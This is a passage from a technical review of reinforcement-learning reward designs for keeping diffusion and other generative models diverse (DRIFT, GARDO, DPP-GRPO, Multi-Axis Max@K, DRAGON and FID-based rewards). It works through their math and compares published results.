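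Liu and colleagues warn that simply adding a diversity bonus to the reward can change the optimal policy, here the generator that earns the highest expected reward. To avoid this, they base DRIFT's bonus on potential-based reward shaping, a technique from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

The technique gives every state a number called its potential, Φ(s), and adds a reward for each step equal to

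F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the need for the second term with a simulated bicycle. Its trainers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential, driving away would cost as much as driving back earns. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form keeps every optimal policy optimal, under conditions that matter here.

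DRIFT uses the diversity d of a partly denoised image as its potential. Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over T denoising steps the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀ·d(x₀) − d(x_T)

Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise, d(x_T), to zero, which leaves γᵀ·d(x₀), a bonus on the finished image. GRPO uses only this total, so with γ = 1 the reward is identical to the plain additive bonus that the technique was meant to improve on. A smaller γ only reduces the bonus's weight. Identical rewards have identical optimal policies, so if the plain bonus can change the optimal policy, DRIFT's can too.

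The classical theorem doesn't justify the claim. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same sum for any task that ends after a limited number of steps. The potential of the first state doesn't change which policy is optimal, because no action affects it. The potential of the last state depends on the actions, so it has to be zero to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. His counterexample has two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent prefers the ending that gives no reward.

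This condition is well known. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state it explicitly in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which the DRIFT paper cites in support of its method. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same difficulty for exploration bonuses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly weaker requirement, that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. A diversity bonus could meet this requirement only by being the same for every finished image, in which case it would no longer favor diverse images.

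The proof in Appendix A of the DRIFT paper does not meet the condition. It follows the 1999 argument, which uses Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The proof subtracts λ·d(s) from Q(s, a) and shows that the result satisfies the equation for optimal values in the shaped problem. Since d(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action does not change.

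The argument works until the last denoising step. There, the equation requires the finished image to have a future value of −λ·d(x₀), but the future value is zero because generation is over. The two agree only if d(x₀) = 0, which the proof doesn't assume, since it allows d to be any real-valued function of the state. Klassen's statement of the result does include the condition that the final potential is zero when γ = 1.

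Imposing the condition would remove the diversity bonus from GRPO. If d(x₀) and d(x_T) are both zero, each image's shaping rewards sum to zero. A method that learns from individual steps could still benefit from these rewards, but DRIFT uses only their total.

The two-composition example shows how the bonus moves the optimum. Suppose the squared distance between a front view and a side view is 1, and between two images of the same view is 0. A model that draws only front views has an average reward of 0.9 and no bonus. A model that draws each view half the time has an average reward of 0.85 and an average bonus of 0.5. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the second model's total under the shaped reward is 1.10, which exceeds the first model's 0.9 despite its lower original reward.

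DRIFT departs from the theorem in two other ways. An image's diversity depends on its siblings as well as its own state. Separate normalisation also changes the effective weight of the bonus from group to group, whereas the theorem assumes a constant weight.

DRIFT's measured results don't depend on the proof, so its failure doesn't undermine them. A bonus that left the optimum unchanged would be a poor remedy for collapse, because Liu and colleagues show that the optimum without a KL penalty is a single image. They say that DRIFT mitigates collapse during training but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. Without the proof, however, there is no assurance that the bonus increases diversity without lowering the main reward. Their tests also suggest a tradeoff, since a large λ interfered with the convergence of that reward.

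### GARDO: multiplying the advantage

GARDO, from December 2025, changes the advantages after GRPO has computed them. He and colleagues use DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, and measure each image's cosine distance from its nearest sibling. The new advantage is

Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ·dᵢ if Aᵢ > 0, and Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ otherwise

where dᵢ is the smallest value of 1 − Kᵢⱼ over the siblings. Their experiments use groups of 24. The full method also applies a KL penalty selectively, to the images whose rewards look least trustworthy.

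He and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, an additive bonus needs a carefully tuned weight to keep either quality or diversity from dominating, whereas multiplication doesn't require putting the two on a common scale. Second, because the multiplication applies only to positive advantages, an image must be both good and unusual to benefit. A strange, low-quality image keeps its full negative advantage, and since dᵢ is never negative, the rule can't turn a penalty into a reward.

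The GARDO paper describes the rule as amplifying the advantages of diverse, high-quality images. With raw cosine distances, the rule would nearly always shrink those advantages, though it would shrink them less for more unusual images. The paper gives the base model a diversity score of 21.84. This is apparently a percentage, which would mean that images for the same prompt have an average cosine distance of about 0.22. An image's nearest sibling is closer than its average one, so a typical multiplier would be below 0.22.

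This upsets the balance within the group, where GRPO's advantages originally sum to zero. If 12 images have advantages of +1, 12 have advantages of −1 and every multiplier is 0.1, the positive advantages now sum to 1.2 and the negative ones still sum to −12. The update then mostly makes below-average images less likely, rather than making good ones more likely. The imbalance grows as the images in a group become more alike. Two identical good images both have a multiplier of zero, so the update doesn't reinforce either.

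Scale therefore remains a problem, but in a different form. An encoder that placed images twice as far apart would double the positive advantages relative to the negative ones, so the choice of encoder partly determines how much the model learns from above-average images. Dividing each multiplier by the average multiplier for those images would keep the positive and negative advantages closer to balance while still favouring unusual images.

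### What each rule does to an unusual image

This example shows the difference between adding and multiplying. In a group of 24 images, 23 are almost identical front views with an average quality of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the last image looks different from all of them. The table gives the last image's advantage in three cases, assuming that its DINOv3 distance from the nearest front view is 0.3, that DiverseGRPO puts it in its own cluster, and that DRIFT uses λ = 0.5.

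| Method | Side view scoring 0.8 | Side view scoring 1.0 | Broken image scoring 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | −0.96 | +0.96 | −4.09 |
| DiverseGRPO | +4.71 | +4.72 | +4.65 |
| DRIFT | +1.44 | +3.36 | −1.69 |
| GARDO | −0.96 | +0.29 | −4.09 |

DiverseGRPO rewards the broken image almost as strongly as the good side view. With a weight of 0.7, the unusual image's bonus is 2.71 higher than the others', which exceeds the largest possible difference between quality scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.1 would still favour the side view, which scores 0.8, but would penalise the broken image. The problem is smaller if the pretrained generator seldom produces broken images. But Liu and colleagues also tested weights of 3 and 5, at which quality would count for even less.

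DRIFT makes the desired distinction because of its separate normalisation. Clipping has no effect here, because when only one image stands out, its diversity advantage is 4.80 before weighting whether or not the cap reduces its bonus. DRIFT's protection of the side view scoring 0.8 also depends on the spread of the quality scores. If the standard deviation of the front views' scores falls below about 0.035, the side view's quality penalty outweighs its diversity advantage, and training starts to remove it. Reward fine-tuning tends to make scores converge, so this could happen late in training, when the protection matters most.

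GARDO is the safest of the three with broken images, but it doesn't help a side view that scores below the group's average. The better side view gets +0.29, which is less than it would get without the rule, but a front view with the same quality and a multiplier of 0.02 would get only about +0.02. GARDO can therefore favour variety among images that already score above the group's average. A bonus can preserve a composition that the reward model consistently scores low only if it can turn a negative advantage positive, as an additive bonus can.

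### Density-Aware Reward Scaling

Multiplication can also happen earlier, before GRPO computes the advantages. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each image's reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ/ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp( −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / (2h²) )

Here yᵢ is the image's DINOv2 embedding and h is the kernel's bandwidth. The sum includes the image itself, so ρᵢ ranges from 1 for an isolated image to G when all G images in the group are identical. It works like a cluster size, but without sharp boundaries between clusters.

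The method trains a small language model to rewrite prompts, and a frozen Stable Diffusion v1.4 makes one image from each rewrite. Because the method does not fine-tune the image generator, its results are only indirect evidence about the other three methods.

Its theory is still useful because it identifies the target distribution of training. Shekhawat and colleagues prove that if each outcome's reward is divided by its exact probability density, the only stable distribution is one where outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. In the two-composition example, that means 53% front views and 47% side views. But a type of broken image scoring 0.1 would also appear, a ninth as often as front views scoring 0.9. To prevent this, Shekhawat and colleagues give zero reward to any image whose similarity to the prompt is 0.2 or less, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

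The first test of the method was a navigation task with four equally good destinations. Plain GRPO ended up at one destination every time, while the density-scaled version sent between 23.6% and 25.8% of its runs to each.

The image results are more mixed. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the method raised the Vendi score from GRPO's 8.76 to 13.04 when the reward combined aesthetics and prompt alignment. CADS, which adds noise to the prompt embedding during generation and needs no training, reached 12.93 with better alignment (0.26 against 0.24). When the reward covered only alignment, density scaling raised the Vendi score from 9.47 to 20.13, but average alignment fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Because 0.22 is barely above the threshold for earning any reward, some of the added variety probably came from images that matched the prompt less closely, although Shekhawat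 and colleagues say that their method avoids a significant loss of fidelity.

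## Scoring the set as a whole

Variety is a property of a set. If a user asks for eight pictures of a giraffe and gets eight front views, each picture may be fine, but the set is still poor. DiverseGRPO, DRIFT and GARDO each use a rule that rewards one image at a time, and the total of those rewards over the group in effect defines a good set. DRIFT's definition is the mean pairwise distance, which can overlook duplicates. The alternative is to define a good set first and then work out how much each image contributed.

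The second step is hard to avoid, because a score shared by the whole group cancels out in GRPO. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about policy gradients in general, where a single score for a whole batch can't separate its good members from its bad ones. Set-level methods therefore differ mainly in how they divide credit among the samples.

### DPP-GRPO: what a candidate adds to a reference set

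Kazimi and colleagues released DPP-GRPO in November 2025 and presented it at CVPR in 2026. It trains a language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to turn a user's prompt into several varied prompts. A video generator, which is not fine-tuned, then makes a video from each one. The diversity reward depends only on the text of the prompts.

For each user prompt q there is a reference set R of varied rewrites. The diversity reward for a new candidate p is the amount by which it raises the determinantal score D of that set:

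gain(p) = D(R ∪ {p}) − D(R)

A candidate prompt p adds little diversity if it resembles the references. An irrelevant prompt would add a lot, so Kazimi and colleagues also reward relevance, which is the similarity of p to q multiplied by the average similarity of p to the references. The diversity and relevance terms each have a weight of 0.5.

Suppose five references all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and to the user's prompt. Four possible candidates would then score as follows.

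| Candidate | Diversity gain | Relevance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variant, similarity 0.8 to everything | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Copy of one reference | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Off-topic prompt, similarity 0.2 to everything | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Copy of the user's prompt | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The first three come out in the right order, but the fourth does not. The user's prompt is not in the reference set, so copying it does not reduce diversity and gives the highest relevance. Kazimi and colleagues want the relevance term to penalise trivial copies, but the published formula rewards them. The first stage of training presumably keeps the model from exploiting this.

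That first stage is supervised. GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 base prompts, and two AI agents expanded each into ten variants. One agent proposed the variants, and the other checked the videos generated from them. Qwen2 trained on these examples for 50 iterations, then with GRPO on the combined reward for about 1,200 more.

GRPO compares each candidate with the others in its group, but the diversity gain does not depend on those other candidates. Two identical candidates receive identical rewards. For a given user prompt and reference set, this is an ordinary reward with a single best answer, so it does not prevent the language model from collapsing onto that answer.

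The variety comes from the input instead. The language model reads the reference set and the user's prompt, and learns to write something different from what is already in the set. In use, it starts with an empty set, writes one prompt, adds it to the set, and repeats until it has enough. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same input could produce a varied set this way, because each new prompt changes the input.

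### How much of DPP-GRPO's gain comes from the set reward?

Kazimi and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts from VBench, a standard video benchmark, with 20 videos for each. The Vendi score rose from 9.20 with the original prompts to 11.29 on the generator Wan2.1, and from 8.10 to 10.30 on CogVideoX. Average agreement between video and prompt, measured by CLIP, also improved (from 0.28 to 0.31 on Wan2.1), as did visual quality according to VideoScore, an automatic rater (from 2.83 to 3.37). Prompts written by GPT-5 gave a Vendi score of only 8.15 on Wan2.1, so more elaborate prompts do not automatically produce more varied videos.

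Participants recruited online also rated sets of four clips for ten prompts on a five-point scale. DPP-GRPO averaged 4.07 for diversity, against 3.10 for Wan2.1 and 2.55 for CogVideoX with the original prompts. It had the highest rating for matching the prompt as well, at 4.28 against 3.80 for Wan2.1.

The ablations make it less clear how much the determinantal reward contributes. Supervised training alone raised the Vendi score on Wan2.1 to 11.05, accounting for almost 90% of the total improvement. Truncated CLIP entropy, another measure of variety in the video frames, instead fell from 19.76 for the original prompts to 14.05 after supervised training, and rose to 31.95 only after GRPO. With the diversity reward but no relevance reward, the Vendi score was 11.72, slightly higher than for the full method, but CLIP agreement fell to 0.255.

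In a separate test, raising the weight on diversity from 0.1 to 0.9 increased CLIP entropy only from 16.0 to 16.9, so the balance between the two rewards seems to matter much less than using both.

The entropy results are also weaker evidence, because the agent that checked the training examples used truncated CLIP entropy and CLIP agreement to decide which variants to keep. This skewed the training data toward prompts that score well on those measures. The Vendi score and the human ratings don't have this problem.

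### What working on prompts gains and avoids

Working on prompts makes training much faster. Wan2.1 takes about 85 seconds to make a video, so generating a group of videos for every GRPO update would be slow, whereas the reward for a prompt needs only a text embedding. Writing the prompt adds about 0.6 seconds per video at inference. A prompt can directly specify a low camera angle or a different subject. The method also works with closed systems such as Google's Veo 3, although Kazimi and colleagues showed only examples for Veo 3 because 1,000 videos would have cost $3,000.

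With this choice, however, the same prompt with fresh noise still gives the same narrow range of videos as before. The training reward also does not measure whether a video follows its prompt, so two very different descriptions earn the full diversity gain even if the generator produces similar videos for both.

Some of the variety in the published prompts is also stylistic. Two of the four variants for a giraffe drinking from a pool ask for a painterly picture in warm colours. Other variants change what the user asked for, such as one that moves a cat eating on a sidewalk to a courtyard. DPP-GRPO is good evidence that a determinantal gain can work as a reward for text, but much weaker evidence that the same reward would restore lost compositions in an image generator.

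### Multi-Axis Max@K: the best image on each axis

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, do fine-tune the image generator. Their method, from July 2026, starts from a list of things that a good set should contain, such as a front view, a side view and a close-up. Each item is an axis, and a fixed scoring function rates every image on every axis. The score of a set is

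S = Σ over axes d of max over images i of r_d(xᵢ)

where r_d(xᵢ) is image i's rating on axis d. Only the best image on each axis counts, so a second excellent front view adds nothing.

The order of the two operations matters. If each image's ratings sum to one, as a classifier's category probabilities do, adding them first would give every image the same total. Taking the maximum first lets different images supply different parts of the score.

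An image's credit on an axis is its margin over the runner-up, or zero if another image does at least as well. This is how much the set's score would fall without it. Take three images with these ratings:

| Image | Front view | Side view | Close-up | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The set scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6. Image 1 leads on the front view, but only by 0.1 because image 2 is nearly as good, and image 2 leads on no axis. Image 3 leads by 0.4 on the side view and by 0.1 on the close-up, even though it is a poor close-up. If a real close-up, rated 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, replaces image 2, the set's score rises to 2.1 and the three credits become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Image 1 has not changed, but its credit is six times as large because it no longer has a near-duplicate.

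Onoda and colleagues generate 16 images per prompt during training and usually set k, the size of the scored set, to the number of axes. They average each image's margin over every subset of k − 1 of the other images and subtract a baseline, so an image that repeats a well-covered category can have a negative advantage. They then divide the advantages on each axis by their standard deviation and add them across axes. This division gives substantial credit to the images closest to a missing category, even when none of them clearly belongs to it. It helps a rare category become more common, but it also amplifies noise in the scoring function.

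When every image belongs to exactly one category and category d has probability q_d, the expected score is

Σ ( 1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ )

For any k above 1, the expected score is largest when all categories are equally likely. The benefit of making a category slightly more common is k(1 − q_d)ᵏ⁻¹, where q_d is the category's share of images. With k = 5, that is 4.80 for a category that makes up 1% of images and 0.13 for one that makes up 60%, so the pressure towards rare categories is strong. With k = 1, the score is constant and there is no such pressure.

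### Results, and the gap between pooled and within-prompt variety

In a small simulation with nine categories, the rarest category rose from 1% of samples to 11%, its equal share, as the theory predicted. Onoda and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour axes calculated from the pixels. They averaged the best rating on each colour over batches of 12 images. This average rose from 0.236 to 0.370, but was 0.227 after training with a version of GRPO that scored each image alone. They multiplied the colour ratings by PickScore because an oversaturated picture could otherwise earn a high colour rating.

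The main experiment concerned the perceived race, in five categories, of people in generated portraits. A CLIP classifier supplied the training ratings. The test used 200 occupation prompts from outside the training set, with 16 images each, and a separate classifier, FairFace, labeled the faces. The Fairness Score in the table is 1 when the five categories are equally common over all the test images and 0 when every image falls in one category. The count-based bonus rewards images from categories that are rare in their group, much like DiverseGRPO's bonus but with labels instead of clusters.

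| Model | Fairness Score | Categories per 16 images | Batches with all five | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.494 | 3.32 | 9.0% | 0.784 |
| GRPO, each image alone | 0.521 | 3.52 | 15.5% | 0.769 |
| GRPO with a count-based bonus | 0.561 | 3.58 | 16.7% | 0.784 |
| Multi-Axis Max@K | 0.771 | 3.70 | 19.2% | 0.793 |

Overall balance improved greatly, with no loss of quality as measured by PickScore. The share of faces that FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%. Onoda and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the count-based bonus partly to its hard labels, which discard partial evidence for rare categories. Softer versions of the count did no better, so the margin rule probably explains part of the difference.

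Variety within a prompt improved much less. If every prompt had produced the same mix of categories as the test images overall, about 65% of batches would have contained all five, but only 19% did. Many prompts must therefore still favour some categories, with different prompts favouring different ones. This is disappointing because the objective scores sets of images made for the same prompt.

The improvement also depends on how the prompt is worded. With prompts of the form "a professional headshot of a" followed by an occupation, the Fairness Score rose from 0.332 to only 0.448. On a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, the score rose from 0.387 to 0.581 with an eighth as many training images per step. Training for gender balance on FLUX failed at first because the base model drew mostly women for the training prompts and mostly men for the test prompts. Training on different occupation prompts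 raised the score from 0.705 to 0.795.

### Representative variety and distance

Onoda and colleagues call their goal representative diversity, which depends on how well a set covers a list of categories rather than on how far apart its images are in an embedding. Once a set contains a strong side view, a second side view with a new background and different lighting adds almost nothing to the reward, even if the two images are far apart. Two portraits that are close together can both receive full credit if they belong to different categories. A distance-based bonus has no list of categories and rewards any differences its encoder registers, including those that come from strange or broken images.

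The list makes the goal explicit and easy to check. But somebody has to write it, and the method does not increase variety in anything the list leaves out. A prompt for "a fantasy landscape" has no obvious set of axes. More axes require larger groups, because the estimator needs more than k images per prompt. The scoring function also has to be reliable on each axis. The CLIP classifier labelled 212 of 500 White faces in a validation set as Latino, so the model could be rewarded for drawing Latino faces when it had drawn White ones. Onoda and colleagues also note that the method can only rebalance categories the generator already produces.

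### DRAGON: raising the Vendi score of a batch

DRAGON, from April 2025, optimises the Vendi score directly. Bai and colleagues tested it on music rather than images, fine-tuning a text-to-music diffusion model that generates 32-second instrumental clips. They measured similarity with CLAP, an encoder that places audio and text in the same embedding space.

DRAGON does not calculate a numerical credit for each clip. It sorts clips into a positive and a negative set:

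1. For each of 40 prompts, the model generates two clips from different noise, which gives two batches of 40.
2. The batch with the higher Vendi score becomes the positive set, and the other becomes the negative set.
3. The algorithm goes through the prompts in order and tries swapping each prompt's two clips between the sets. It keeps a swap only if the positive set's Vendi score rises.
4. A preference loss then trains the model to produce clips like those in the positive set and unlike those in the negative set.

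A swap can never lower the positive set's score, though a single pass may miss the best of the 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements. The procedure works for any score that can be computed for a set, even one that isn't differentiable. Its drawback is that each clip gets only a positive or negative label, so a clip that adds a lot of variety counts no more than one that barely improves the score.

The sets also contain only one clip per prompt, so the Vendi score measures variety across prompts rather than within them. DRAGON therefore shows that training can raise a set-level score, but not that it can prevent the within-prompt collapse seen in image generators.

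Training on the Vendi score alone raised the score by 41%, from 12.2 to 17.2, over 2,185 test prompts, but quality dropped sharply. The clips beat the base model's on predicted aesthetics only 21% of the time, and their average agreement with the prompt, measured by CLAP, fell from 0.300 to 0.142. Quality dropped even though the loss uses the base model as a reference and about a tenth of the training clips came from that model.

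Bai and colleagues then alternated at random between the Vendi score and an aesthetics score as the reward. The Vendi score rose by 11%, to 13.6, whereas training on aesthetics alone with the same loss lowered it to 10.8. Predicted aesthetics improved slightly, from 0.187 to 0.222. The researchers describe the result as diverse, high-quality music, which seems generous, because agreement with the prompt fell to 0.285 and the CLAP embedding distance between the generated clips and a reference collection of real music doubled, from 0.107 to 0.224. Their listening test also included neither model trained on the Vendi score.

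### Vendi-score guidance without fine-tuning

A year earlier, *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) used the Vendi score to guide sampling without changing the model's weights. The method keeps a memory bank of the images already generated for a prompt. As it denoises the next image, it estimates the finished picture every few steps and nudges the image in the direction that would most increase the bank's Vendi score. This requires a differentiable version of the score but no rule for dividing credit, because only one image changes at a time.

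The results show the same danger as DRAGON's. On prompts for everyday objects in different parts of the world, guidance by the Vendi score alone increased recall, the share of the variety in real photographs that the generated images cover, from 0.337 to 0.470. But precision, the share of generated images that resemble real photographs, fell from 0.413 to 0.349, and agreement with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.180.

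Askari Hemmat and colleagues fixed this by adding a second Vendi term that pulls each new image towards a few real photographs of the object. With only two photographs per object, recall rose further, to 0.493. Precision recovered to 0.424 and agreement with the prompt to 0.254, both slightly better than without any guidance.

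## Comparing the set with a collection of reference images

Distance measures how much images differ but not in what way, so a bonus based on distance alone can favour a broken image as readily as a side view. Multi-Axis Max@K solves this with a list of categories. Another solution is to collect images that already have the desired variety and reward the model for producing a similar mix. The collection then determines which differences to reward and how much variety is enough.

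### The Diversity Reward

Miao, Wang and colleagues, in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach in 2024, before GRPO reached image generation. Their Diversity Reward compares five generated images with about 50 reference images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which estimates the gap between two distributions from a few samples of each. The reward is this gap with its sign reversed:

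R = 2·S(generated, reference) − S(generated, generated) − S(reference, reference)

where S is the average similarity between two different images, one from each of the named sets. The first term draws the generated images towards the references, the second pushes them away from each other, and the third is constant. For models that generate from a class label, the embeddings come from Inception-v3, an image classifier. For text-to-image models, they come from CLIP.

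Each image's reward is the amount by which R would fall without it. Suppose the references are 25 front views and 25 side views, and two images have a similarity of 1 if they show the same view and 0 otherwise. A broken image has a similarity of 0 to every other image. The table shows the reward of the last image in each group of five, next to the reward it would get if the set's score were the mean pairwise distance.

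| Group | Mean distance alone | Diversity Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four front views, one side view | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Four front views, one broken image | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Two front views, two side views, one broken image | +0.13 | −0.07 |

With the references, the side view gets twice the reward of the broken image. But the broken image still gets a positive reward in the collapsed group, because almost any change from four front views brings the group closer to the references. Its reward is negative only when the rest of the group is already balanced. A reference collection therefore reduces the need for a separate quality reward but doesn't eliminate it.

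Miao and colleagues justify these credits with a rule that adding an image must never lower the set's score. MMD does not satisfy this rule. In the first group, each front view has a credit of −0.10, and for this estimate the credits in a group always sum to zero. Negative credits do no harm in training, since a redundant image should become less likely.

The first test involved no training. From each of 10,000 sets of ten images of one ImageNet class, the researchers kept the five with the highest reward. Compared with choosing five at random, this raised recall from 40.2% to 47.7% and lowered precision from 85.8% to 83.3%. Keeping the five with the lowest reward cut recall to 27.7%, so the reward tracks variety even with only five images.

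They then fine-tuned the generator on 100 ImageNet classes. The results depend on guidance, a setting that makes images more typical of their class but less varied. At a guidance scale of 3, recall rose from 40.4% to 49.3% and precision fell from 82.1% to 81.3%. At a scale of 1, recall rose from 55.1% to 59.6% and precision improved slightly. For a scale of 4, the published recall and precision are identical to those of the selection test, which looks like a copying error. Two or three generated images were too few for a useful reward, and using more than five gave no further improvement.

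The text-to-image test used a single prompt, "a headshot of a person", for which Stable Diffusion drew mostly young people without glasses. The reference set for correcting the shortage of glasses had 25 celebrity photographs with glasses and 25 without. The published divergences imply that about 90% of faces fell in the larger category before training and at most 52% afterwards. Training with a similar set for age reduced the larger category's share from about 98% to 51%. CLIP supplied both the embeddings for training and the labels for the test, so the test could miss mistakes that CLIP makes consistently.

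### Target proportions instead of images

*Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, also from 2024, replaces the reference images with target proportions. For each prompt, the model generates 16 pictures of people and a classifier sorts them into four skin tones. The reward is

R = −√( Σ (share of tone a − 1/4)² ), summed over the four tones

This is close to what Miao and colleagues measure, except that they use embeddings and photographs instead of labels and an even split. If the similarity in MMD is 1 for two images with the same label and 0 otherwise, the gap between the two distributions is exactly the sum under the square root.

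All 16 images in a group receive the same reward. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which would cancel this reward out, but this method normalises over a whole batch of 128 prompts, so images from a balanced group get a higher normalised reward than images from an unbalanced one. Within a group, a portrait with the most common skin tone still gets the same reward as one with the rarest.

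On prompts for portraits of people in 100 occupations, the imbalance in skin tone fell modestly, from 0.556 to 0.453, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.87 means every portrait has the same skin tone. That is roughly what would happen if the most common tone went from 73% of portraits to 64%, with the others sharing the rest equally.

Training only on ImageReward, a model of human preference, increased the imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659. Training only on the skin-tone reward reduced it to 0.479, but also lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. A model trained on both, along with a reward for drawing the requested objects, had an imbalance of 0.499 and an ImageReward score of 0.701. Combining the rewards therefore kept most of the improvement in balance and most of the gain in preference.

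### FID and its appetite for images

The usual measure of the gap between generated and real images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It describes each collection by the mean μ and covariance matrix C of its Inception-v3 embeddings, and compares the two as if both were Gaussian distributions:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + trace( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r·C_g)^½ )

where r stands for real and g for generated. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images have a standard deviation of 1, a generator with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a distance of 0.25, and so does one with 1.5. Unlike a diversity bonus, FID penalises too much variety as well as too little.

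An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 images. The standard evaluation uses 50,000. Generating that many for every training step would be far too slow, and would produce a single score with almost no information about any particular image. Yang and colleagues tried a smaller sample by training generators on the FID of a single batch, but the generators got worse.

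### Replacing 50 images in 5,000

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by changing only a small part of a large set. Its method, subset-replace, starts with a pool of 5,000 generated images, balanced across the ImageNet classes. It swaps 50 random images for new ones of the same classes and computes the FID between the updated pool and 5,000 real photographs. The negative of that FID is the reward for all 50 new images.

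Many sets of 50 go through the same procedure, and their rewards show which sets bring the pool closer to the photographs. The model trains only on the best quarter of the new images, and it generates a new pool every ten steps. The FID from 5,000 images is much too high (about 14.5 before training, compared with less than 9 from 50,000 images), but this matters little because the bias is about the same for every set. Computing the FID takes only 8% of the training time.

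Li and colleagues applied the method to SiT, a generator that takes a class label instead of a prompt. After 450 training steps, FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. The same distance computed with DINOv2, an encoder not used in training, fell from 230.39 to 164.88, so the model had not just learned to exploit Inception, the encoder used to compute FID. When they trained SiT on ImageReward until the score stopped rising, FID went up to 34.26. Images of the same class became nearly alike, and many had strange rainbow patterns.

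This contrast shows how far a per-image reward can move a model's outputs away from real photographs. It does not show that the distribution reward would prevent this, because neither model was trained on both rewards. A user who fine-tunes for human preference needs to know what happens when the two rewards conflict.

The gain was also more in realism than in variety. Precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729, while recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The share of real images with a generated image close by rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Li and colleagues fairly describe diversity as well preserved, but there is no clear sign that it increased. FID can improve a good deal only because fewer images are distorted.

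The improvement also depended on the sampler. FID improved steadily when the tuned model generated images with the added noise used in training, but barely changed with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. Li and colleagues therefore also tried using the reward to learn how to average eight saved versions of a model, without changing the denoising. This lowered the FID of another generator, EDM2-XS, from 3.74 to 3.52.

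### A share of the score for each image

In subset-replace, 50 images still share one reward, so a poor image can benefit from 49 good ones. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, give each image its own score, the leave-one-out FID:

rᵢ = FID(without image i) − FID(with image i)

The reward is positive if removing image i would worsen the match with real images. The method keeps running averages of the features' means and variances over many batches, so it doesn't need thousands of images per step. It also ignores correlations between features, which makes the calculation fast enough to repeat for every image.

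Baran and colleagues used GRPO to train LlamaGen, which is not a diffusion model. Given a class label, it generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. The reward was the sum of the leave-one-out FID and two per-image rewards, one for matching the class and one for human preference. The SiT experiments did not use this combination.

| Training of LlamaGen-L | FID | Recall | Distance between images of a class |
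|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Per-image rewards | 6.37 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Per-image rewards, leave-one-out FID and entropy bonus | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The last column is the average DreamSim distance over eight images per class. It matters because the running averages pool all the classes, so FID mixes variety within a class with variety between classes. By this measure, the full method kept the within-class variety that the per-image rewards alone would have reduced. The smaller LlamaGen-B did less well, and its recall fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

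The leave-one-out reward achieved this together with a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. FID was 6.21 without the FID reward, 4.96 without the randomness bonus, and 10.14 without the KL penalty, the last far worse than before training. When the FID reward was the only reward, the KL penalty made almost no difference (FID was 4.07 with it and 3.97 without). The drift therefore seems to come from the per-image rewards, which the FID reward was too weak to counteract at equal weights.

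FIDgrad, from Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, takes the same idea to its limit. Instead of removing an image, it asks how fast FID would fall if the generated distribution gave slightly more weight to that image. If u is the difference between the image's embedding and the generated mean, the reward is

r = −2(μ_g − μ_r)·u − uᵀ(I − B)u + constant

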